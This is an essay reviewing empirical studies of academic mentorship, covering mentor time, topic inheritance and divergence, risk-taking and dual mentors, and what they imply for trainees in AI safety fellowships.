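Ma and colleagues suggest that mentors who later win prizes pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems, frame questions and present results, which trainees can apply to new topics. If so, a trainee can learn a mentor's taste without taking over the agenda, which would be good news for fellowships. But the researchers inferred the mentors' ability from their prizes and the transfer of knowledge from the trainees' success, and did not measure tacit knowledge itself.

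Career length could also explain part of this result. Suppose two trainees each write five papers with their mentor. Without the mentor, one writes five more and leaves research, and the other writes 95 more over the next 30 years. The mentor co-authored 50% of the first trainee's papers and 5% of the second's, although both worked equally closely with the mentor during training. People with long careers also have more time to drift to other topics and win prizes. The regression adjusts for citations and co-authors, which partly reflect career length, but not for career length itself or the number of papers. The finding is therefore weak support for advising trainees to avoid their mentor's topics.

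### The mentor's time and career stage

If mentors influence their trainees by teaching them, trainees who get more of a mentor's time should benefit more. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, looked at how many trainees a mathematician's trainees went on to supervise, using the records of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. Mathematicians with more trainees also published more and were more often members of the National Academy, though the number of trainees doesn't measure research quality.

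To find out what chance alone would produce, Malmgren and colleagues shuffled the genealogy 1,000 times. Each mathematician kept the same graduation year and the same number of trainees, but the links between mentors and trainees changed. They then compared the real trainees with the shuffled ones:

- Trainees of mentors who supervised fewer than three people went on to supervise 37% more than expected.
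- Trainees of mentors who supervised ten or more did so 29% more than expected if they graduated in the first third of the mentor's career.
- Trainees of those same prolific mentors supervised 31% fewer than expected if they graduated in the last third.

The trainees of prolific mentors did well early in the mentor's career and badly late in it, which a fixed gift for mentoring cannot explain. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that such mentors may put less and less effort into each trainee as their careers go on. They also suggest that the most ambitious students may seek out rising mentors, while less ambitious ones go to established figures. The data fit both explanations. Either way, a mentor's total record of successful trainees is a poor guide to what a new trainee can expect, because much of it may date from decades earlier.

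The regression by Ma and colleagues points in a similar direction. Trainees were less likely to win prizes if their mentor had more students, and also if they came later among the mentor's students.

*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed work on competition for a mentor's time. It is a preprint on 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a later version in 2025 as "Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups". According to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), that version uses data from more than 1.5 million researchers and reaches the same main conclusions.

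In the preprint, a trainee's group is everyone who graduated under the same mentor within five years of the trainee. Groups in the largest quarter for a given year count as big, and those in the smallest quarter count as small. Trainees "survive" if they supervise at least one trainee of their own within 25 years.

By the 1990s, the survival rate was between 30% and 40% lower for trainees from big groups than for those from small ones. Physics World's *Early career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave* reports that the rates for physics in 1990 were 61% for small groups and 33% for big ones. But survivors from big groups had more citations and more trainees than those from small groups. In the early 1990s, survivors from big groups were among the 5% most cited in chemistry and physics about 16% to 18% more often than their numbers would predict.

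Higher dropout from big groups could produce this advantage among survivors even if their training were no better. Suppose that six of every 100 entrants become highly cited, whichever kind of group they join, and that all six survive. With the survival rates for physics, highly cited researchers would make up 10% of survivors from small groups (6 of 61) and 18% of survivors from big groups (6 of 33). When Xing and colleagues averaged over all entrants, including those who left, trainees from small groups did better on citations in all three fields and on number of trainees in two of them.

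Xing and colleagues also matched trainees from big and small groups on the trainees' early records and their mentors' records. Coming from a big group was still the most significant predictor of dropping out, and trainees whose mentors published more each year also dropped out more often. They think the most likely reason is that busy mentors have little time for each trainee. In big groups, the trainees who survived had written more papers with their mentor during training than those who dropped out, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. But this may be because mentors write more papers with trainees they already consider promising.

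Trainees who wrote papers with their mentor during training also tended to be cited more later. This fits the career-length explanation for why Ma and colleagues found the opposite, since they measured the mentor's share of everything the trainee ever wrote.

The gaps in volunteer genealogies could also create part of the survival difference. If a mentor trained six people and two survived, the survival rate is 33%. If the genealogy leaves out three of the dropouts, the mentor appears to have trained three people, with a survival rate of 67%. Xing and colleagues chose the three best-covered fields to limit this problem but could not eliminate it.

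Their definition of survival also fits AI safety badly. A former fellow who spent a career on a company's safety team and never supervised a student would count as a dropout. MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, so its groups are small by academic standards. A mentor's own job probably limits their time with each fellow more than the other fellows do.

### Dismissed professors and patenting advisers

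Stronger evidence comes from cases where something other than ability changed whom trainees learned from. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the Nazis' expulsion of mathematics professors from German universities. In April 1933, the government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. By the end of 1934, the universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. The dismissed professors were 18% of the total but had produced 47% of the field's output in leading journals, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin five of 13, while Hamburg and several other departments lost none.

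The dismissals had nothing to do with how good each department's students were, so Waldinger could compare how students' results changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere. Suppose the share of students who published their dissertation in a top journal fell from 30% to 15% in the affected departments and from 20% to 18% in the others. The 2-point fall would probably have happened anyway, so the dismissals would account for 13 of the 15 points. This comparison removes the effect of any lasting difference between departments, such as Göttingen always having attracted better students. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the dismissals.

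The study covered 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938. It measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised the chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19%, and added 6.3 lifetime citations to an average of 11.

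These effects are large, and the usual selection of able students into good departments cannot explain them. Some selection may have returned after 1933, though, because German students changed university about once on average, and able ones might have avoided a department that had just lost its best people. The data also include only students who finished.

The study identifies the effect of a whole department, including lectures, seminars and advice from several professors, rather than the effect of a single supervisor. It also does not show how the lost professors would have helped their students. They might have taught them better judgement, but they might also have recommended them for jobs, and a mathematician in exile could hardly recommend anyone for a German chair. For AI safety, the result is at least as relevant to a fellowship's office and wider community as to the choice of one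 mentor.

Established researchers seem to depend much less on the people around them. *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's companion study of the same dismissals, found that the quality of the local department did not affect professors' own productivity. It attributes the difference to young researchers not yet having professional contacts outside their university. Many fellows also lack such contacts.

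Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, studied whether advisers pass on the habit of patenting, rather than whether they make researchers successful. Young biomedical scientists choose an adviser for a few reasons, mainly the adviser's science, and are then exposed to the adviser's other attitudes too. A postdoc who joins a laboratory to study a certain protein may find that its head patents everything. If the postdoc later patents too, selection is a less likely explanation than it would be for the postdoc's interest in the protein, because patenting was not the reason for choosing the laboratory.

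Some scientists may still have wanted a commercially minded adviser, so Liu and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The first gives more weight to trainees whose match with their adviser was less likely. A trainee who joined a patenting adviser counts 1.25 times if the chance of doing so was 80% (1 divided by 0.8), and five times if it was 20%. This makes the trainees of patenting and non-patenting advisers resemble each other in every recorded characteristic. The second method uses an instrument, a factor that affects which adviser someone gets but has no other connection with whether they patent. Both methods, along with qualitative evidence, indicated that young scientists adopt their advisers' orientation towards commercial science.

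This supports the claim that mentors pass on attitudes, which are closer to research taste than a prize is. It does not show that the attitudes are good or that they lead to success. A similar design in AI safety could look for habits that fellows took over from their mentor but that had played no part in their choice of stream, such as how much evidence to require before publishing. Those habits would be better evidence of influence than continued work on the mentor's agenda.

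In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned students either an entrepreneur or a non-entrepreneur as a mentor. Students with an entrepreneur were more likely to choose an entrepreneurial career, and the effect was largest among those whose parents were not entrepreneurs. Because the assignment was random, selection can't explain the difference. But the result may not apply to research taste, because a good conversation might prompt someone to become an entrepreneur, while judging research problems well takes practice.

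### How much of the association is influence

In the raw data, trainees of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize, which is 4.2 above the ratio of 1 that would mean no difference. The matched regression reduces that excess to 1.1, or about a quarter. This quarter is only a rough estimate of the mentors' influence, and nobody knows whether it is too high or too low. The regression can't remove selection and favouritism that the data don't record, and it removes some of the mentors' influence by adjusting for the trainees' own citations and co-authors.

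Hidden selection would have to be strong to explain the remaining ratio of 2.1 by itself. Suppose some trait, such as a liking for slow and ambitious problems, makes a person five times as likely to win a prize. Half of future prizewinners' trainees would need to have it, compared with 11% of other trainees. That is a big difference to go unnoticed among people who chose between mentors with matching records and then found similar jobs. Shares of 40% and 20% would be enough to explain the ratio of 1.4 for joining the Academy, which is much easier to believe.

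So selection alone probably doesn't explain the result for prizes, though it could explain most of the other two results. Favouritism could explain part of all three. Waldinger's results make it very unlikely that senior researchers have no influence, since students' careers suffered when good professors disappeared for reasons unrelated to the students. But we can't use those results to estimate how much of the association between individual mentors and their students' success comes from the mentors' influence.

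A reasonable guess is that mentors account for a quarter of the raw advantage in prizes, but the true share could be much lower or higher. How much of that quarter comes from research taste is even less certain, because the estimates would also include the effects of contacts, confidence and skill at presenting results. The estimates also come from doctoral training, and a mentor has far less time to influence someone during a fellowship.

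## How far trainees follow their mentors' topics, and what distance is worth

In the regression by Ma and colleagues, trainees' odds of winning a prize rose steadily with the distance between their topics and their mentor's. An equation of that form can't show whether too much distance lowers the odds, or whether distance already helps in the first years after training. Later studies have looked at both questions.

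### Topics, approaches and independence

Topic inheritance means that a trainee keeps working on the mentor's topics after the training ends. A trainee can inherit topics and still be intellectually independent, because independence depends on who makes the decisions. A committee of the US National Academies defined an independent investigator as someone free to define the problem "and/or to choose or develop the best strategies and approaches" to it. By this definition, researchers are independent if they keep a mentor's problem but decide how to approach it, or if they find a new problem for the mentor's methods.

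Suppose a mentor analyses language models' internal activity to study whether the models conceal what they know. One fellow might keep the question but answer it by observing how models behave under different incentives. Another might keep the technique but use it to study whether models recognise when someone is testing them. Measures based on words or citations would put both fellows at some distance from the mentor without showing whether the question or the technique had changed.

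These measures also don't show why a trainee changed topics. Topic divergence, the distance between a trainee's published topics and the mentor's, is therefore only a rough guide to independence. A fellow may move away only because a new employer assigned a different topic, and another may compare several agendas and independently choose to return to the mentor's.

### The independence paradox

*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how far trainees' topics diverge from their mentors'. It covers about 500,000 pairs of mentors and trainees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. The pairs come from the Academic Family Tree, and the papers come from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. The study includes only scientists with at least 20 papers.

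For each pair, they built a network of all the papers either person had written. They linked two papers if at least one later paper cited both, because papers cited together tend to be about the same subject. An algorithm then divided the network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. Each cluster of ten or more papers counted as a topic.

A topic is new if the trainee published on it and the mentor did not. R is the share of a trainee's topics that are new, so it is 0 for trainees who work only on their mentor's topics and 1 for those who share none of them. A mentor's topic is primary if the mentor has written more papers on it than on their median topic, and secondary otherwise. Suppose a mentor has written 50, 30, 12 and 8 papers on four topics. The median is 21, so the first two topics are primary and the last two are secondary. A trainee who publishes on two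 of these topics and two new ones has an R of 1/2.

Xing and colleagues looked at trainees who had published their first paper before 1990, so that they could follow whole careers. Most of the elite, defined as the 20% with the most citations, had combined their mentor's topics with new ones. Elite trainees were less likely than trainees in general to work only on the mentor's topics, and slightly less likely to work only on new ones. A larger share of the elite than of all trainees had an R above 1/2, but a smaller share had an R above about 0.8.

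The study also measured divergence on a continuous scale, as the average number of links on the shortest paths between each of the trainee's papers and each of the mentor's. If each has written two papers, and the four shortest paths between them are 1, 2, 2 and 3 links long, the distance is 2. In all three fields, trainees' total citations rose with distance up to a moderate distance, then fell.

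Xing and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts a trainee's impact as a + bD − cD², plus terms for other characteristics, where D is the distance. Both b and c were positive, so predicted impact peaks at D = b/2c. The result held when they adjusted for career length, number of papers and the mentor's citations, and when they measured distance using the text of titles and abstracts instead of citation links. The "paradox" of the title is that independence helps only up to a point. The researchers suggest that trainees who go further lose access to their mentor's contacts and resources, and that papers on an unfamiliar subject tend to get fewer citations.

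The shape seems fairly robust, but it is a poor guide to any one career, because the full equation explained only 16% to 20% of the variation in trainees' impact. The distance also covers everything the mentor and trainee ever published, including topics the trainee took up decades after training. Well-known scientists find it easier to get money and staff for a new line of work, so success may lead to divergence as well as result from it.

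### The mentor's secondary topics

Xing and colleagues advise early-career researchers to consider starting in their mentor's secondary topics and branching out from there. In the first ten years of their careers, trainees overall had about as much impact in their mentor's primary topics as in the secondary ones. Secondary topics then brought clearly more impact, and after about 20 years new topics also brought more than primary ones. Elite trainees who eventually surpassed their mentor's total impact had concentrated on secondary topics from the start.

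Few trainees had more impact than their mentor in the mentor's primary topics. Between 56% and 61%, depending on the field, had less impact than their mentor in both primary and secondary topics. Another 2% to 5% had more impact in both, and 1% had more in primary topics alone. In chemistry, about 37% had more impact than their mentor in secondary topics alone.

Part of that contrast follows from the definitions. The mentor in the example above wrote 80 papers on primary topics and 20 on secondary ones. If every paper earned the same number of citations, a trainee with 25 papers of each kind would surpass the mentor in secondary topics and fall far short in primary ones, even though the trainee's work was equally good in both. Trainees also work on fewer primary topics than secondary ones, which by itself reduces the share of their impact from primary topics.

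A mentor's secondary topics may still be a good place to start. The mentor knows enough to give useful advice on them but has probably not yet published the most obvious results, and the trainee competes less with the mentor for attention. But the figures don't show that a given paper would do better on a secondary topic than on a primary one.

The sample also limits the advice. The regression includes only trainees with careers of at least 30 years, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't count people who tried to become independent early and then left academia. Impact here means citations, which are a poor measure of how well someone designs research or trains others. Rarely cited work is also underrepresented in the network, because papers are added to it when later papers cite them together.

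### Keeping a topic in the first years

A larger set of short-term results comes from *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 239,931 mentor-trainee pairs in the biosciences who had written at least one paper together. The outcome was the number of papers each trainee published per year in 6,847 journals that rank in the top 5% on three citation measures. Topic continuity was the share of the trainee's own topics during training that reappeared afterwards. This differs from closeness to the mentor's topics, though the two probably overlap a good deal because bioscience trainees usually work in the mentor's laboratory.

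They define training as lasting until three years after graduation, to allow for publishing delays. The table compares trainees with above-median continuity to similar trainees with below-median continuity, counting years from the end of training.

| Years in which continuity was measured | Years in which output was measured | Difference in papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4 to 10 | +0.51 |
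| 1 to 3 | 6 to 20 | +0.55 |
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | +0.35 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | −0.29 |
| 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | −1.03 |

Trainees who kept more of their topics in the first three years published more later. Over long periods, those who kept more of their topics published less, but only when continuity and output were measured over the same years. Zeng and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should keep their topics at first and drop them later, because nobody assigned trainees to keep or drop topics, and matching can't remove all selection bias. The comparison also leaves out everyone who published nothing in these journals during the years in question. When the years coincide, the direction of influence is also unclear, since a productive researcher may take on new topics because the work is going well.

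The calculation may also contribute to the reversal. If continuity is the share of old topics that reappear, a person's score can't fall as the period gets longer. Yet the average score was 0.176 over five years and 0.127 over whole careers. The career sample had about 6,300 more people, but even if they had all scored zero, the average would have fallen only to about 0.158. The calculation may instead have divided by all of a trainee's topics, old and new. Someone who kept two of four old topics would then score 2/5 after adding one new topic, but 2/16 after adding 12. Adding new topics would therefore make prolific researchers appear to have abandoned their old ones.

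The first two rows are better evidence, because the trainees made their choices before they produced the output. Even there, the link weakens with time. In a separate regression, an increase of 0.1 in early continuity went with 3.7% more papers in years 4 to 10 and 2.5% more in years 6 to 20. Early continuity may make it easier to keep publishing through a change of job, but it could also be a sign that a trainee's first topics were good.

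### Writing papers with the mentor after training

Trainees can stay on a mentor's topic without co-authoring with the mentor, and the evidence on co-authorship is different. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (Rosenfeld and Maksimov, 2022) tracked the share of each researcher's papers that included their former adviser, year by year after the PhD. The sample was 3,401 researchers who had published for at least five years after graduating, 993 of whom had published for at least ten. Clustering sorted them into three groups by how the share changed.

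| Co-authorship with the adviser | Share of PhD papers written with the adviser | Average h-index after 5 and 10 years | Average citations after 5 and 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 49% | 24 and 38 | 2,311 and 4,520 |
| Faded over about five years | 61% | 22 and 36 | 1,924 and 3,682 |
| Continued | 69% | 20 and 32 | 1,622 and 2,541 |

Researchers who stopped publishing with their advisers almost at once did significantly better on both measures than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Those who continued also had careers about 10% shorter. Rosenfeld and Maksimov conclude that young computer scientists should generally stop publishing with their advisers, and do so early.

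Their argument depends on the claim that the trainees had similar promise. As evidence, they point out that the advisers of those who stopped at once and of those who tapered off had similar records. But the trainees already differed at graduation. Those who stopped at once had written an average of 4.08 papers during the PhD, compared with 3.45 for those who tapered off, and had written a smaller share of their papers with the adviser. Some people may be more independent and productive throughout, and stopping may have added nothing.

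The measure also favours productive people, because every paper written without the adviser lowers the adviser's share, however closely the two still work together. The similar finding by Ma and colleagues had the same weakness. Later graduation may explain the shorter careers. Researchers who continued had graduated 1.5 years later on average, which alone would make their careers 10% shorter if careers in the data average about 15 years.

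*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) compares topic and co-authorship in the same people, using roughly 8,000 economics PhD graduates from eight elite US universities and their advisers. Graduates whose thesis cited an adviser's work published about 15% more papers in leading journals over the next six years. Those who had already published with an adviser by graduation did no better or worse than others. Zeng and colleagues also found that early topic continuity went with publishing more, while trainees who had written a larger share of their training papers with the mentor later published less in highly cited journals. They warn that this is no reason to recommend less collaboration with mentors.

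Neither pattern proves influence. Angrist and Diederichs tried to remove selection by comparing whole cohorts. If strong students merely seek out certain advisers within a university, a cohort's average success should not change when the mix of advisers does. The estimates from this method for citing an adviser or writing with one were too imprecise to be informative.

### Early success and later eminence

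The results look contradictory only if success means the same thing in each study.

| Study | Measure of closeness | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angrist and Diederichs | Thesis cites an adviser | Papers within 6 years | Closer trainees do better |
| Zeng and colleagues | Topics kept in the first 3 years | Papers in years 4 to 20 | Closer trainees do better |
| Rosenfeld and Maksimov | Share of papers written with the adviser | Citations after 5 and 10 years | Closer trainees do worse |
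| Xing and colleagues | Topic distance over the whole career | Citations over at least 30 years | Moderate distance is best |

*Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, a study of biomedical scientists by Ding, Liu and colleagues, also found an early advantage for staying close to an adviser's research. It covered 11,289 people who had trained with 5,632 advisers and gone on to run their own laboratories at US universities. Over their first ten years running a laboratory, those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), published more and received more citations. Their work was no less disruptive, meaning that later papers were no less likely to cite it instead of earlier research.

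Ding and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to tacit knowledge, which trainees can use more fully if they stay close to the work in which they learned it. The way NIH awards grants may also explain part of the advantage. According to the National Academies committee, reviewers scored proposals with preliminary results highly, so new investigators tended to continue their postdoctoral projects. A scientist who changed topic had fewer such results, however good the new idea was.

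In another version of the study, with 15,271 scientists, Ding and colleagues found only weak evidence that overlap increased scientific impact. They also found that the advantage of overlap shrank as the adviser's status rose. They compared trainees of the same adviser and looked at what happened when advisers won major awards. Perhaps other scientists credit a famous adviser for any work in the same area. If so, a trainee has more reason to move away from a prominent mentor than from an obscure one.

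Staying close to a mentor's topics therefore seems to help early in a career, when researchers need to publish, win funding and keep a job. Distance matters more for eminence, which depends on other people associating a body of work with one person. A researcher could meet both needs by staying near the mentor's topic at first, publishing increasingly without the mentor, and adding new topics over the following decade or two. This fits all five studies, though none tested it as a strategy.

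The evidence is weakest on survival in research. Ding and colleagues include only people who obtained a laboratory, and Rosenfeld and Maksimov only those who kept publishing for five years. Angrist and Diederichs come closest to avoiding this problem, because they include everyone who graduated and count people who never published as zero, and their result favours closeness. Leaving out people who did not last could change what trainees should conclude from the inverted U. Suppose researchers who last 30 years at a moderate distance are 1.5 times as likely to become eminent as those who last 30 years close to their mentor. Moderate distance would still be the worse choice for someone starting out if it reduced the chance of lasting that long by more than a third.

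### Moderate distance in a young field

Researchers can't look up the best distance for AI safety on the curve from chemistry or physics, because the method needs clusters of at least ten papers and enough later papers to link them. Many AI safety mentors have been in the field for only a few years and may have one such cluster or none, and a typical fellow leaves with one or two papers. There would be no secondary topics to identify, and R would be undefined for most fellows.

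The reasons for keeping some distance from a mentor's topic also apply differently in AI safety. Even the central questions of an agenda are often unanswered, so a fellow can do original work without leaving it, whereas in an older field a mentor's main topic may have so few obvious results left that a trainee has to move to find any. But an AI safety agenda may depend on a guess about how future systems will work, and a fellow who stays close to it shares the risk that the guess is wrong. That risk is smaller in a long-established topic in chemistry, which rests on assumptions that many people have tested.

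A trainee could keep a moderate distance by changing either the question or the approach, but not both, so that the mentor can still judge much of the work. In the earlier example, the fellow who keeps the question about concealment but studies behaviour would still benefit from the mentor's knowledge of what counts as concealment. The fellow who applies the mentor's technique to a new question could still ask the mentor whether a strange result is an error. Someone who changes both would have to rely on the mentor's general judgement, which may not carry over. The nearest equivalent to a secondary topic would be an idea on the mentor's project list that the mentor finds promising but has hardly worked on.

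In the careers that Xing and colleagues studied, new topics took about 20 years to overtake the mentor's primary ones. A fellow who expects the most important work on AI safety to happen within a few years has little reason to plan for eminence in the 2040s, and more reason to give weight to the early-career findings, which favour staying fairly close to the mentor's topic at first. But those findings measure success in grants and journal papers, and a funder of AI safety research that cared less about preliminary results could remove part of the advantage of staying close.

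Fellowships could study their own alumni to test whether moving away from a mentor's topics leads to better research. They could ask two researchers from outside the stream to record separately whether the question and the approach had changed in each fellow's first project without the mentor. They would need to trace every fellow, including those who left research, and judge the projects by their results as well as by citations. Comparing fellows within a stream would remove differences between mentors, though fellows who leave their mentor's topics would probably still differ in other ways from those who stay.

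## Mentors, second mentors and the willingness to take risks

Risk in research is the spread of a project's possible outcomes, so a trainee who leaves a mentor's topics doesn't necessarily take more risk. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of leading to a paper with 10 citations, another has a 10% chance of leading to a paper with 90 citations, and each otherwise leads to nothing. Both have an expected value of nine citations, but the second is riskier because its standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 27 rather than 3.

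Which project suits a trainee depends on what the next employer or funder wants. If one published paper is enough, the first project gives the trainee a 90% chance of success and the second only 10%. If only an outstanding paper will do, the first project is useless. A mentor who supervises 20 projects of the second kind has an 88% chance of at least one success, while a trainee with time for two of them has a 19% chance.

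A project is novel if it combines ideas, methods or materials that nobody has combined before. Novel projects are often risky, but running a standard safety test on a new model is a new combination that is almost certain to produce a result, while an attempt on a famous old problem can fail for years even if it combines nothing new. A trainee can also take a large risk while staying very close to a mentor, if the mentor's whole agenda is a gamble. Xing and colleagues found that a moderate distance from the mentor's topics is associated with the most citations on average, but this tells us little about how much citation counts vary.

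### What risky projects earn

The best-known measurements of risk in the choice of research problems come from biomedical chemistry. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) built a network of chemicals from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals if the same article mentioned both. They called a project a "jump" if it introduced a chemical that was new to the literature, "new" if it linked known chemicals for the first time, and "repeat" if all its links already existed.

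Scientists mostly repeated. Of the links published between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% already existed, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. The less common projects earned more citations in their first three years:

| Kind of project | Average citations | Success rate at which it matches a repeat project |
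|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | |
| New | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat project's rate |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat project's rate |

The last column divides the citations for a repeat project by those for the riskier one. If 80% of repeat projects led to a paper, for example, jumps would have to succeed 52% of the time to earn as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues doubt that jumps succeed that often, and conclude that a scientist who only wanted citations would choose repeat projects. But this is a judgement about plausibility, because their data contain only published work and they could not observe how often each kind of project fails.

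Citations also varied more for the rarer kinds of project, which Foster and colleagues take as a sign of risk. Part of the extra variation could come from these projects' higher average citation counts. Doubling the citations of every paper in a group would double the standard deviation without making any paper more likely to be ignored.

Foster and colleagues suggest that the hope of exceptional recognition leads scientists to take more risk than citations alone would justify. They looked at 7,594 winners of 137 prizes and found that, in the 30 years before the award, the winners' articles introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists' articles did. They leave open whether prizewinners start more risky projects, choose them with more foresight or are just luckier. If the winners only succeeded more often at risks that everyone takes, their published work would look much the same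 as if they had taken more risks, and a trainee would learn little about risk by copying them.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of research falls as scientists move further from their earlier work, and called this the pivot penalty. A reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the breadth of the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards.

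Most people who enter AI safety from another field are pivoting, even if they then follow their mentor closely. Established scientists who pivot leave behind expertise, contacts and a reputation. Newcomers have less of these to lose, so the penalty for pivoting might be smaller for them, or even absent.

Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large US university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. They measured the size of each pivot by how much the text of published abstracts differs between the two subjects. Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, an average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%.

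Those who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, students who had made an average pivot were 10.7% less likely to graduate than those who had not pivoted (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 19%). They published about as much as other students, received about as many citations, and on the main measure were no more likely to be in the top 20% of their cohort for either. A pivot of this kind therefore differs from the second project in the example above, because the pivoters took longer to graduate without getting a better chance of an exceptional result.

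The comparison covers only early publications, so a benefit could appear later. Slower graduation may also be partly due to extra courses that a fellowship does not require. But a doctoral student who needs more time can often take it, while a fellow who spends the first month of a three-month programme learning the basics of a new field has only two months left for research.

Xiang and colleagues also looked at who wrote the applicants' references. An average pivot lowered an applicant's chances by about 1.1 percentage points without a referee who published in the new field, and by about 0.3 with one, a 74% smaller drop. The difference was not statistically significant on their main measure of distance, though it was on two others. It may also have little to do with the letter itself, because applicants who know a researcher in the new field well enough to ask for a reference have often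 already worked in it.

### Creative mentors and the freedom to explore

In *Mentorship and creativity*, Wang and Shibayama (2022) studied whether 143 professors of life sciences in Japan passed on a taste for unusual work to their 685 PhD students. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list contained a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About 10% of papers meet this test. Earlier research found that such papers are more often highly cited, but their citation counts vary more and they take longer to gain recognition. This measure of novelty is therefore related to risk but does not capture it directly.

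In this study, a mentor's creativity is the share of novel papers among those the mentor published before the student's PhD began. It had no significant effect on the students' own share of novel papers during the PhD. Once they held faculty posts, students whose mentor's share was 10 percentage points higher had a share 3.3 points higher, compared with an average of 11.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 0.2 to 6.4 points.

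The effect depended on how the mentor supervised. Wang and Shibayama asked mentors how large a part their students played in choosing topics, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, analysing data and writing papers. A 10-point difference between mentors was associated with a difference of about 8 points between their former students when students led all five tasks, but with no significant difference when students had no part in any of them.

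They found a similar pattern for "exploration", which they measured by how little the references in the student's papers overlapped with those in the mentor's earlier work. At an overlap of 30%, a more creative mentor made almost no difference to the student's later novelty. With no overlap, the 10-point difference between mentors was associated with a difference of about 6 points between their students. So a trainee who works on a creative mentor's own problems may pick up little of that creativity.

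Wang and Shibayama argue that creative mentors influence their students and don't merely attract creative ones, because students who were already creative should have shown it from the start. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because chance could easily explain the gap between the estimated effects during the PhD (0.17) and afterwards (0.33), each of which has a standard error of about 0.15. Students also wrote only 3.5 papers on average before graduating, so their share of novel papers is very noisy at that stage. The way Japanese students choose laboratories is stronger evidence against selection. They often join as undergraduates, before anyone can judge their research, and in a further survey 86% said they had chosen their laboratory for its research area, compared with 23% for its research performance.

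When 160 former students described their thesis topics themselves, the result for exploration still held but the long-term result for autonomy did not, perhaps because the sample was smaller. The long-term findings also cover only the 252 students who got faculty posts and had papers to assess, which leaves out students whose unusual work ended their careers.

Among students with creative mentors, those with more autonomy tended to publish fewer papers during the PhD, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. If the effect is real, autonomy reduces a trainee's output early on, while the benefit, a greater share of novel work, comes years later.

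### Trainees with two mentors

A trainee can also get unusual combinations of ideas by learning from two people. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 groups of three in the life sciences, mostly in neuroscience, each made up of a trainee, their graduate mentor and their postdoctoral mentor. The researchers counted trainees as continuing in academia if they went on to train at least one person, which 60% never did.

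Liénard and colleagues compared the text of abstracts by each trainee and their two mentors, leaving out papers co-written by the pair being compared. Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors' work was dissimilar and their own work was close to both. The researchers call this intellectual synthesis. For instance, a trainee might learn to record from neurons under one mentor and to model decisions under another, then use the recordings to test the models.

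The first half of this claim has better evidence than the second. Only 2,109 of the groups had enough data for the final statistical model. In that model, having dissimilar mentors still predicted that a trainee would continue, but the trainee's closeness to the graduate mentor was left out because it did not improve the predictions. Dissimilarity added only about a fifth as much to the model's accuracy as the number of people the postdoctoral mentor had trained per decade. Each additional trainee per decade raised the odds of continuing by 8.9%.

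Selection is a problem here too. To work with a second mentor in another specialty, a trainee has to persuade that mentor to hire them, and people who can do so may already be more adaptable than others.

In Liénard and colleagues' data, the mentors came one after the other. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied something closer to joint supervision. They counted how many PhD students were later supervised by each of 95,502 people in the Mathematics Genealogy Project who had earned doctorates between 1945 and 2000. Their model separates the chance of never being in a position to supervise from the number of students supervised by people who are in that position.

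Each additional supervisor lowered a trainee's odds of never supervising anyone by 27.5% and raised their expected number of students by 29%. Wuestman and colleagues acknowledge that skilled students may attract more supervisors, but expect this bias to be small because they adjusted for how many students the supervisors had trained. That adjustment is only a weak control for the trainee's own ability.

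Gaps in the genealogy could also make having a supervisor look more valuable than it is. The published averages imply that about 4,500 people had no recorded supervisor, half the number who had two. Volunteers may also have missed the students of people with no recorded supervisor.

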